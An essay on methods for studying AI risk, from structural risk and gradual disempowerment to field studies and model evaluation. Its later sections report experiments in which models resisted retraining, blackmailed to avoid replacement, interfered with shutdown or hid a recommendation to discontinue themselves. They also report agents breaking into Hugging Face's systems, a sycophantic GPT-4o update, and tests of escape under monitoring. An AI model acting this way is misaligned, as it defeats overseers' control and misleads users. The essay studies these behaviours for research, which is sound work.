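*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of risk. An *accident* happens when an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. *Misuse* is unethical use, such as making a fake video to disrupt an election. A *structural* risk arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, so that even competent, well-meaning people face pressure to make dangerous choices.

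Their historical example is the European railways in 1914. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking train timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and spread a war that many of those governments saw as defensive. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. An equivalent for AI would be software that helps one country track another's nuclear submarines. The second country might escalate first in a crisis because it feared losing its ability to retaliate, and the resulting war might involve no AI weapons.

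A small example shows how such pressure works. Two companies compete for government contracts worth 10. Each can test its product fully or skip some tests, and each company that skips tests lowers both companies' returns by 2 because of lost public trust. If only one company skips tests, it wins 6 of the 10 at first, and 8 after a new AI tool speeds up development.

| What the companies do | Result before the tool | Result after the tool |
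|---|---|---|
| Both test fully | 5 each | 5 each |
| Only one skips tests | 4 for that company, 2 for the other | 6 for that company, 0 for the other |
| Both skip tests | 1 each | 1 each |

The tool changes each company's better choice from testing fully to skipping tests, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 5. Replacing a reckless manager at one company would not help that company, because it would get nothing by testing while the other skips tests. A fine of more than 1 for skipping tests would make full testing the better choice for both again.

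Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would stay much the same if one person or company behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide. The assumption fits better when there are many companies. In the example, one careful company would halve the number that skip tests, but in an industry with fifty competitors it would hardly change the total.

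The three kinds of risk also overlap. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe looked at first like an accident, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe emphasise the engineers' fear that oversensitive brakes would make their car look worse than competitors'. Most failures involve some mixture of bad intentions, incompetence and bad incentives, so looking for all three in each case is more useful than assigning the case to one category.

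### Why governments might come to need citizens less

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues applied structural reasoning to whole societies. They argued that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system seized power and AI capabilities never jumped suddenly. They called this *gradual disempowerment*. Their argument about the state has five steps.

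1. Governments look after citizens partly because they need them. Citizens do the work, pay the taxes, serve in the army and staff the offices that carry out orders.
2. AI systems become better and cheaper than people at more and more of this work. Companies and agencies that use them outperform those that don't.
3. Wages shrink as a source of tax, and governments rely more on the owners of AI systems. Software also takes over administrative and security work that officials could once have refused to do.
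4. Strikes, tax refusal and disobedience lose force, so a government pays less of a price for neglecting its citizens.
5. People who have lost income and influence have fewer ways to win them back. The losses reinforce one another until nobody can reverse them.

Each decision along the way may be reasonable. For example, a tax office may adopt a faster system to collect taxes, without any intention of weakening democracy.

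A simple formula describes the fourth step. Let *w* be the share of government revenue that depends on citizens' work, and *s* the share of workers who go on strike. If strikers pay average taxes, the government loses *w* × *s* of its revenue while the strike lasts. If *w* is 70% and *s* is 20%, it loses 14%. If AI reduces *w* to 10%, the same strike costs it 2%. The formula omits votes, courts and the press, which also constrain governments, and the possibility that officials care about citizens for reasons other than revenue.

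*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* supports the first step with a historical hypothesis. Industrialisation brought workers together in cities, where they could organise strikes, while governments came to rely on mass taxation and on people's willingness to fight in wars. Citizens may therefore have had unusual leverage in this period. The essay acknowledges that historians have no single accepted theory of what caused democracy.

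The end of conscription is a partial test of whether citizens keep their rights when they lose leverage over their government. Britain stopped calling up young men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and citizens of neither country lost the vote as a result. People can evidently lose one source of leverage and keep their rights. But both governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes, so the test provides little evidence about what would happen if citizens lost all their leverage at once.

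### What oil states suggest

The closest existing parallel is the *rentier state*, which gets most of its revenue from a source other than taxing its people, usually oil. If governments neglect citizens they don't need, we would expect these states to be less democratic.

Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that such countries might have been undemocratic before they found oil. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing reliance on natural resources did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised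 their oil and began to receive much more of the income from it.

If that reply is right, a lot depends on who receives the income from AI. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that this income is likely to be internationally mobile. A country that imports its AI systems might lose wage tax revenue without being able to tax the foreign companies whose systems replaced its workers. Unlike the government of an oil state, its government would be poorer and no more independent of its people.

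The same paper gives oil as a partly encouraging precedent, because durable public institutions have turned concentrated oil income into assets that benefit the population broadly. Governments could do something similar with income from AI. But one of the paper's examples of public ownership is Abu Dhabi, a monarchy, where people may benefit from the state's investments without being able to remove those who control them. Sharing the income from AI would therefore prevent poverty, but it would not by itself prevent disempowerment.

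AI could weaken citizens more than oil does, because an oil state still needs people as clerks, police officers and soldiers. But Norway was an established democracy long before it discovered oil, and it has remained one. The evidence from oil states makes it plausible that income from outside the population helps an unelected government stay in power, but it doesn't show that such income would end an established democracy.

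### Whether everyone would lose power, or only most people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that citizens could lose their leverage but doubts that everyone would lose power. Unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend, somebody will own them and receive the income they produce. Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would compete until they had all lost control, because they could get honest warnings from their own AI systems and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He thinks the likely result is extreme concentration of power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

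Whether power passes to particular people or nobody is in control makes little difference to an ordinary citizen, who would lose her influence either way. It matters more for policy, because competition law, taxation or public ownership could restrain particular people, but it is much less clear whom a law should target if nobody is in control.

Davidson's argument relies heavily on ownership, which depends on a state to enforce it. Someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but someone who lived entirely on investments could lose everything through one change in the law. Formal authority can also outlast real power. Britain's tax office still works in the king's name, although he has no say in what it collects. This example is weaker evidence that power shifts quietly than it first appears, because British kings lost much of their power through civil war and the threat of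 revolution.

Davidson also expects gradual problems to be easier to solve, because society can study them as they appear and respond. This is a good reason to delay some kinds of work, provided that the early losses do not damage society's ability to respond. According to the fifth step of the argument, they will damage it, so the disagreement is largely about whether people would notice in time.

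In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for including feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process down, and for treating people as onlookers. But English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to get limits on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ so much. The EU's stronger social security, for example, might cushion the loss of jobs.

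This criticism makes a smooth, worldwide decline seem less likely, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so workers would have the most power before AI had replaced many of them. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers, which would help if they acted early.

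### AI as a social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans suggest starting from a comparison of large models with markets and bureaucracies. They think it is misleading to treat the models as intelligent agents. Markets and bureaucracies let people use information spread among many others by reducing it to manageable summaries, which leave things out. A market reduces the circumstances of buyers and sellers to a price, and a bureaucracy reduces people's lives to categories such as "single parent". A large model similarly produces useful but incomplete summaries of a huge collection of writing and images.

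Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 comments on a plan to move a public service to the telephone, and uses a model to summarise them in five themes. If 100 of the comments come from deaf people who could not use the new service, the summary may not mention them. The officials would still be in control, but they would be relying on a distorted account of the comments. If a researcher checked the summary against a random sample of 500 comments, only about five would be from deaf people, so she should also search for comments from groups that a summary is likely to miss.

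*How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, had earlier described intelligence as social and relational. It warned that trying to build autonomous systems that outperform people tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. Both works draw attention to who designs the systems and who can correct them.

The comparison with markets and bureaucracies fits a tool that summarises documents better than it fits agents that act on their own, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. It is also compatible with gradual disempowerment, since markets and bureaucracies can produce results that nobody involved wants. It adds a long record of how societies dealt with earlier technologies of this kind. For example, labour laws and administrative courts limited some of the harm from markets and bureaucracies, though often only after decades of conflict.

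### How fast institutions change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on what AI can do. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

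Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability but in need of serious reform. They contrast this position with two others. Some people expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, while others treat existing professions and regulations as fixed and want AI to fit around them. In medicine, the first group predicts rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years however quickly AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but also want to ask whether testing could be made faster. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

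If they are right that change will be slow, governments will have more time to notice and respond to a loss of citizens' influence. But slow change does not guarantee safety, because gradual disempowerment is itself slow. Competition could also weaken the obstacles that slow change. If one country cut its costs sharply by letting software decide benefit claims, others would face pressure to do the same.

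The 2026 article announces a new research organisation, so it mostly states a position without testing it. Researchers could test the position by measuring how long after AI becomes able to do a task organisations start using it routinely. Suppose AI matched experienced staff at checking planning applications in 2026 and half of all local councils were using it for this by 2034, a delay of eight years. If the delays for later tasks were six, four and two years, organisations would be slowing AI's effects less and less, and the position would become harder to defend.

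### Four methods for claims about whole societies

Researchers can examine such claims using four main methods. For each method, the table gives a claim it suits and the evidence that would count for and against that claim.

| Method | Example of a claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical comparison | Governments that need their citizens less treat them worse | Rights repeatedly shrank after governments became less dependent on citizens, with no other obvious cause | Rights survived or grew in most such cases |
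| Comparison between countries | Rapid adoption of AI makes governments less responsive | Responsiveness falls more where adoption is faster, although the countries had previously changed alike | The change is the same everywhere, or began before adoption |
| Political economy | Dependence on AI companies for revenue gives their owners political influence | Governments that depend more on these companies grant them more concessions | Such governments tax the companies heavily over their objections |
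| Indicators over time | Citizens are losing their ability to challenge official decisions | Fewer appeals succeed each year, although checks find as many wrong decisions as before | Appeals correct the same share of wrong decisions, or more |

*Historical comparison* is unreliable when a researcher chooses the parallel that suits her conclusion. She can reduce this risk by first listing the features that matter, such as a new source of revenue and less need for soldiers, and then including every case that has them. But no past technology could do clerical, police and military work at once, so researchers can use history to study how each mechanism operates but not to estimate how strong they would be together.

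*Comparison between countries* helps to separate AI's effects from worldwide trends. Suppose researchers measure what share of the proposals supported by most low-income voters governments adopt. In ten countries that adopt AI quickly, the share falls from 40% to 30%, and in ten that adopt it slowly, it falls from 40% to 36%. The estimated effect of faster AI adoption is an extra fall of six percentage points. This assumes that the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which researchers can partly check by comparing the groups' trends before AI arrived. The estimate would be too low if competition with the fast adopters also made governments in the other countries less responsive to low-income voters.

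The choice of documents can affect such comparisons too. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) coded 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, as well as AI strategies from thirteen countries. All the strategies strongly emphasised economic development, while structural risks such as the concentration of power got little attention. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium to high on safety, but its speeches rated low. A researcher who collected only one kind of document would have misjudged the country, and neither kind shows what its government does in practice.

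In *political economy*, researchers study how money and political power affect each other. They identify who gains from a policy, who loses from it and who can block it, then predict what each group will do. To measure market concentration, they often add up the squares of companies' market shares. If three companies each have 30% of AI sales and a fourth has 10%, the sum is 3 × 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.28. Dividing 1 by this gives about 3.6, so the market is as concentrated as one with about 3.6 companies of equal size.

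Market share is only a rough guide to power. Four competing companies might all rent their computers from one supplier, which could then put pressure on any of them. A government may also be able to make a company withdraw a product, as American officials did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. A study of concentration across society therefore has to record which organisations can block the actions of others, as well as how much each company earns.

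*Indicators* are useful only if researchers choose them in advance and know what else could move them. For example, the share of revenue from taxes on wages might fall because AI is replacing workers or because the population is ageing. Election turnout could stay high even as elected politicians decide less. Researchers are safer tracking several indicators with different weaknesses and saying beforehand which combination of results would be worrying.

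### Whether structural claims can be tested

Sceptics who say that claims about whole political systems can never be disproved are right about claims that give no date and no intermediate steps. If democracy survives another ten years, someone who believes it is declining can say that the decline is slow, and if people protest, that the protests won't last. Even precise claims can stay unresolved for a long time. Historians still disagree about the railways of 1914, after a century of study and with large archives to draw on.

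Dividing a claim into steps makes much of it testable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes permanent disempowerment as a sequence in which important authority passes to AI systems, people lose meaningful influence, the realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Each transition needs its own evidence. If a ministry delegated thousands of decisions but could still take them back, the sequence would stop at the first step. If each of the three transitions had a 50% chance of happening once the previous step had occurred, the chance of going from the first step to the last would be 12.5%.

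Simulations cannot supply the missing evidence. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models governments that concentrate on visible crises and neglect long-term problems until they can no longer deal with them. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern falls beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a procedure for contesting decisions. These figures follow from the equations and starting values Sahoo chose. They would be more convincing if the model correctly predicted something measurable, such as a fall in the number of officials working on long-term planning.

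Researchers can also test the assumption in structural explanations that one actor's restraint makes little difference. When an AI developer delays a release for safety reasons, researchers can record whether its rivals speed up, carry on as before or slow down too. If rivals often slowed down, individual decisions would matter more than the avalanche comparison suggests. This is quite possible in an industry with only a few leading companies.

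A prediction can also fail because people believed it. Jedlička describes the opposite case, a bank run, in which customers' fear that a bank will collapse makes it collapse. If a government taxed AI companies heavily because it feared disempowerment, and citizens then kept their influence, that would not show the fear was baseless. Researchers can allow for this by making conditional predictions, for example that if taxes on wages fall below 30% of revenue and no new tax replaces them, governments will cut support for people without work within five years.

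Permanence is the hardest part to test, because once anyone could observe it, it would be too late to act. But researchers can test whether a change is becoming harder to reverse. A benefits office could work without AI for one week every year and record how many claims its staff completed. If they completed 90% of the normal number in the first year and 20% in the fifth, the office would know that it was losing the ability to work without AI, while it could still hire and train people to restore that ability.

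## What contextual evidence can support, and how it joins tests of the model

Most contextual studies cover one hospital, one city or a few courts, so they do not show whether their findings hold elsewhere. For example, a benefits office that worked without AI for one week a year would learn only whether its own staff could still cope. Readers of these studies usually work somewhere else and need to know which findings still apply.

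### What carries over from a few sites

A *mechanism* is an account of how one thing leads to another under certain conditions, and a *frequency* is how often something happens. A mechanism found at one site may also operate at another, but the frequency may be quite different there because it depends on how common the conditions are.

At Duke, for example, nurses who had to phone an unfamiliar physician about an unexplained sepsis score often read the patient's chart first, which could delay the call. Suppose a researcher finds that nurses delay 70% of calls to strangers and 20% of calls to physicians they know, and that 80% of calls go to strangers. The share of delayed calls is then

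0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%.

At a small hospital where only 10% of calls go to strangers, the same mechanism would delay 25% of calls (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2). An estimate of 60% would be far too high there, though a manager would still be right to expect nurses to hesitate before phoning strangers.

The mechanism could also be false. If nurses at the small hospital delayed calls to friends and strangers equally often, unfamiliarity would not be the cause. Even a real mechanism might stop operating if the software began to explain its scores, since nurses would have less need to prepare. A researcher who wants others to use a finding therefore has to state the conditions it depends on.

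People can apply a mechanism too widely. Chen and Metcalf describe how socio-technical theory spread from coal mining to manufacturing, cybersecurity and the electrical grid. This spread shows that many researchers found the theory useful, but not that it was correct in each field.

Small samples can reveal common problems but are poor for measuring how many people they affect. If a problem affects 20% of staff, ten randomly chosen interviewees have an 89% chance of including at least one person affected. If it affects 5%, the chance is only 40%, so hearing nothing about a rare problem is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. If two of the ten mention a problem, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

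### Judging qualitative work

In *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba proposed four criteria for judging qualitative research. The table applies them to the interviews that Sandhu and colleagues conducted at Duke.

| Criterion | What a reader checks | The Duke interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Did the researchers look for evidence against their account? | They reported physicians' complaints as well as nurses' approval |
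| Transferability | Do they describe the setting well enough to compare it with another? | They explain who phoned whom, and that nobody could give reasons for the scores |
| Dependability | Can a reader follow how the notes became findings? | They describe each stage of coding |
| Confirmability | Do the conclusions come from the evidence rather than the researchers' interests? | Five of the nine team members were named inventors of the model, which is a reason for caution |

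Lincoln and Guba largely left it to the reader, who knows the second site, to decide whether a finding transfers. This is sensible, but it works only if the researchers report the details that matter there. A study that failed to mention that the nurses did not know the physicians would be of little use to the small hospital.

### What researchers say about studying people

Many people who work on AI risks want more evidence of this kind than they collect. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They asked about "human research", meaning any study that gathers data directly from people, including interviews, experiments and fieldwork.

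The research team recruited mainly from attendees of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and found others through social media and searches for people who had written prominent papers. Of the 93 participants, 32 did technical work, 26 did sociotechnical research, 25 worked on governance and 10 on philosophy or ethics. About 91% worked in North America or Europe, and only seven worked in industry. The interviewees had volunteered for a follow-up, and ten of them already had direct or related experience of human research, so people who doubt its value are probably underrepresented. The research team had a stake in the subject, since all of its members had done human research.

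Participants rated how often they used various kinds of human research and how much they would want to use them. In every discipline, and for every kind of research, they wanted to do more than they did. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the question about what they wanted mentioned no costs, so participants could easily give high ratings.

They also preferred field studies to laboratory studies. Bo and colleagues interpret this as a preference for realistic conditions over experimental control. They found no clear preference between numerical and qualitative research, between experiments and observation, or between representative and specialised samples.

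In a survey, technical researchers valued human methods less than sociotechnical researchers did. Participants rated ways of studying four risks: the loss of programming skills, the decline of minority languages, biased decisions and human extinction. For severe risks that already exist, sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points above other methods on a five-point scale. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers and 0.33 points weaker for future risks. If these effects add up, technical researchers would have almost no preference (0.09 points) for severe future risks such as extinction. The survey offered only a few methods for each risk, and different examples might have produced different ratings.

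The interviews suggest that some of this reluctance is reasonable. One governance researcher called existing randomised trials of people using AI poorly designed and controlled, and a philosopher criticised how studies measure trust. Other objections came from unfamiliarity. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, while a sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale did not see that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people".

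Time and money were the largest obstacles. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), participants rated lack of time 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of access to participants 1.8. Doubts about whether human studies were useful or robust scored 1.2. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000. Another had lost a grant and abandoned a study that would have cost $300,000, though that study involved neuroscience and so was probably more expensive than most. A third said fieldwork might take ten times as long for a smaller study.

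Some obstacles were social. Several junior researchers had supervisors who discouraged human studies, and one of these researchers planned to fit them into a doctorate that looked like ordinary AI research. Another feared that colleagues would dismiss such studies as "woman" research and stop taking her seriously as a theorist.

Bo and colleagues warn against *human-washing*, the superficial inclusion of people to make research look valid, and do not conclude that every project should include human participants. For example, a company might ask 20 volunteers whether a medical chatbot was pleasant to use and then advertise it as tested with patients. Readers can ask whether anything the volunteers said could have delayed the product. If not, the study was human-washing, no matter how many people took part.

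### Fieldwork and the pace of new models

Elish and Watkins's study at Duke lasted two years, and a chatbot can change many times in that period. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year. At that rate, users would meet about ten versions during a two-year study. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said that researchers cannot always test frequently updated models with human participants.

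The findings that go out of date fastest are those about a particular version, such as its error rate, the share of its suggestions that people accept, and the workarounds people use for its faults. Estimates of how often something happens can also go out of date for reasons unrelated to the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that such figures might change materially as it refined its definitions and measurements and as users' behaviour changed. A later figure could therefore differ even if users were no more or less attached.

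Findings about working habits usually last longer. Some of Penda's clinical officers wrote up their notes after the patient had moved on, and a better model would not change that. Findings about interests and authority may last longest. Before any court gave judges risk scores, they had reason to fear releasing someone who then committed a violent crime.

A mechanism identified in an older study can stop operating when one of its conditions disappears. The photocopier Suchman studied failed to detect its users' confusion because it could register little beyond which buttons they pressed. A chatbot can ask a user what she is trying to do, so it may detect some of the confusion that the photocopier could not. A researcher can check whether the condition still holds without repeating the whole study.

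Results from tests of the model also go out of date, often on the day of an update, but the tests are much cheaper to repeat than fieldwork. An organisation could therefore rerun them after every update and send observers back only after a change to something that mattered in the earlier fieldwork. Duke, for example, would have little reason to repeat its observations if the sepsis model only became slightly more accurate, but good reason if the software began to explain its scores or send alerts straight to physicians.

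### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. It divides safety evaluation into three layers, each of which adds more context. Its main example is misinformation.

At the *capability* layer, evaluators test the AI system and its technical parts, for instance by measuring how often it makes false statements. At the *human interaction* layer, they study what happens when people use the system. Whether a false statement misleads someone depends on who reads it, what they want it for, and whether the product labels it as AI-generated. At the *systemic impact* layer, evaluators look for effects on society, the economy and the environment. For example, trust in the news might fall, and how far it falls could depend on whether people have a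 reliable fact-checking service.

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and the boundaries between the layers are loose. For example, Weidinger and colleagues cite the developers' paper on Sepsis Watch as an example of studying human interaction, and Elish and Watkins's report on the same tool as an example of studying systemic impact.

Their survey of evaluations published up to October 2023 found few at the second and third layers. Bo and colleagues point to large experiments since then on emotional reliance and on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But they report that human studies are still rare in published research.

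### How field findings change a model test

People in a clinic or office rarely describe a problem in terms a test can measure. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) recommends turning what matters to them into defined concepts and linking each concept to something an evaluator can observe.

Duke's physicians, for example, complained about calls about patients they were already treating. An evaluator could define a useful alert as a correct one that arrives before the physician's first order for sepsis treatment, and count such alerts in hospital records. Suppose 20 of one model's 100 alerts are correct, but only 8 of those arrive in time. Another model has 15 correct alerts in 100, and 12 of those arrive in time. The first model does better on the usual measure, the share of alerts that are correct (20% to 15%), but the second has a larger share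 of useful alerts (12% to 8%).

OpenAI changed its tests after ignoring a qualitative warning. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases on the basis of qualitative warnings, even when the quantitative results were good.

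OpenAI thinks one cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Any company that trains on its users' approval could have this problem, though the share of sycophantic answers would vary.

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models, after studying real conversations and doing research with users. On a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, automated graders judged 97% of the updated GPT-5's responses acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version.

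The new test measures only part of the original concern. According to a technical addendum from OpenAI, another language model checks the responses for content that company policy disallows. A chatbot could pass while some users still neglected their friends for it. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow users over several months.

Even good test questions can give misleading results if evaluators ask them under the wrong conditions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output depended on the interface and on whether the model could search the web. Evaluators should therefore test the product people use as well as the model behind it.

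### How model tests can guide fieldwork

Observers can in turn use the results of a model test to decide what to look for. The American standards institute, NIST, is developing a programme that combines model tests with observation. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, had people try to make them break their rules, and had other people use them for ordinary tasks.

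The table compares the first and third of these tests for three applications, using example scores from NIST (2025). Higher scores mean more risk, and the maximum is 10. The last column is the average of the five ratings that trained annotators gave in both tests. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each had a different task.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Ordinary use, full score | Ordinary use, the five shared ratings |
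|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planner | 6.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Trip planner | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The meal planner looked much riskier with fixed prompts than in ordinary use. The eight prompts included a request for burgers, "the more raw, the better", and one for a patient with coeliac disease, whereas field testers planned meals around their own diets and preferences. The prompts were probably harder than most users' requests. The TV guide's full score was higher in ordinary use, but most of the difference disappears when the comparison uses the same ratings. The full score also included extra ratings and users' questionnaires, so the difference reflects what NIST measured as well as how people used the guide.

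These are small tests, with only three fixed prompts for the TV guide, but they suggest how each method could improve the other. NIST could replace some fixed prompts with requests that field testers made. Because the meal planner did poorly, field researchers could look for users with coeliac disease, whom a small group of testers might not include.

NIST published a planning manual for such evaluations in September 2026. According to a notice from UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, NIST also asked for comments on a four-stage method for fitting tests to the real-world risks of a particular system.

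### Whether the hazard is in the model or the setting

Researchers who agree on combining methods can still disagree about where danger comes from. Some believe risk arises only when people use a particular system for a particular purpose, while others believe a sufficiently capable agent is hazardous wherever anyone uses it.

Part of this dispute is about words. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A hazard could therefore come from the model while the setting determines the size of the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly treats capabilities as sources of risk but not as risks in themselves. The remaining disagreement is about how far an organisation can control a hazard that comes with the model.

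An AI system's setting matters because the same action can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot spilling water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even autonomy is a property of the deployment, because the same model can either answer single questions or plan and act continuously. An organisation can also remove a danger without changing the model, for example by denying it access to payments.

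*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes the safety of a whole system from security, the enforcement of limits that its owner has set. It argues that much of what companies and laws call AI safety is security, but accepts that such limits can still reduce harm. Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself.

The case for testing the model itself is strongest when agents can change their setting. An organisation's controls work only while the agent cannot get round them, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, before they were in ordinary use. A harmful tendency from training would also be present in every copy of the model, so thousands of organisations with different rules could have the same problem at once.

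There is some experimental evidence of such tendencies. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) cites artificial test scenarios in which models, without being instructed to, resisted retraining, used blackmail when threatened with replacement, or interfered with their own shutdown. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats dangerous capabilities such as deception and cyberattack as a separate category of risk. This classification does not show how often a model would use those capabilities.

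People who worry about powerful models have long accepted that how a model is deployed affects its risk. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists factors such as the number of users, the length of the tasks a model can carry out alone, and how closely the provider monitors its outputs.

Researchers could distinguish between the two views by testing several models in several settings. The table shows three possible results for two models in two workplaces. Each figure is the share of tasks in which the model does something its users would forbid.

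| Where the hazard lies | Model A, clinic | Model A, bank | Model B, clinic | Model B, bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | 1% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| In the setting | 1% | 8% | 1% | 8% |
| In the combination | 1% | 8% | 8% | 1% |

Tests of the model would be a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere if the first pattern were common. If the third were common, an organisation would have to test each model in its own setting.

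Two large experiments come close to this design. Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested 23 models in 11 simulated environments and collected more than 600,000 samples. In one, an assistant that sorted messages for a chief executive could hide a recommendation to discontinue it. The researchers varied 12 features of each environment. Six were strategic, meaning that they affected whether misbehaviour would serve the model's goals, such as a threat to replace it. The other six, such as the date, were not. They estimated the probability of misbehaviour as

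*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁ − … − *c*₁₂)),

where each *c* is the effect of one feature and *b* covers everything else about that model in that environment.

Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with people's, and telling the model to act independently or to avoid actions people would disapprove of. Strategic and non-strategic features had about equal influence overall, and the strategic ones did not matter more in more capable models. More capable models did tend to be more sensitive to goal conflicts with people, though models varied a lot.

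Both sides can use these results, because an organisation can reduce the danger by changing its instructions, but a strong reaction to an instruction is a property of the model. If 1,000 organisations adopt a model and 1% of them give it a risky instruction, about ten will be exposed to the danger. A field researcher should therefore collect the instructions that organisations give their agents, which someone observing the staff might not think to ask for.

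The researchers released their code and transcripts, so anyone can take the analysis further, for example by dividing *b* into a part for the model, a part for the environment and a remainder for the particular combination of the two. The relative sizes of the three would correspond to the three rows of the table. But the environments were artificial, and the researchers had to adjust them because the early versions typically produced no misbehaviour. Much of the misbehaviour that did occur was fairly harmless.

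The other experiment varied the software around the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of *scaffold*, software that organises a model's work on a task. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third split each question between several copies of the model and lowered the score by 7.3 points, largely because it removed the answer options from most of the copies' instructions.

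The averages hid large differences between models. With the third scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy test fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. This resembles the third row of the table and supports Gringras's advice to test each configuration separately. However, the tests covered bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and needless refusals, so they provide little evidence about agents that try to escape control.

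For such agents, the most informative evidence would be whether the same safeguards keep working as models improve. Researchers could put each new model in the same isolated test environment, with the same monitoring, and try to provoke an escape. If the escape rate stayed near 1 in 1,000 over several generations, that would be good evidence that a well-run organisation can contain the hazard. If it rose to 1 in 100 and then 1 in 10, the safeguards' success with one generation would be a poor guide to how well they would contain the next, and developers would have to reduce the hazard in the model itself.
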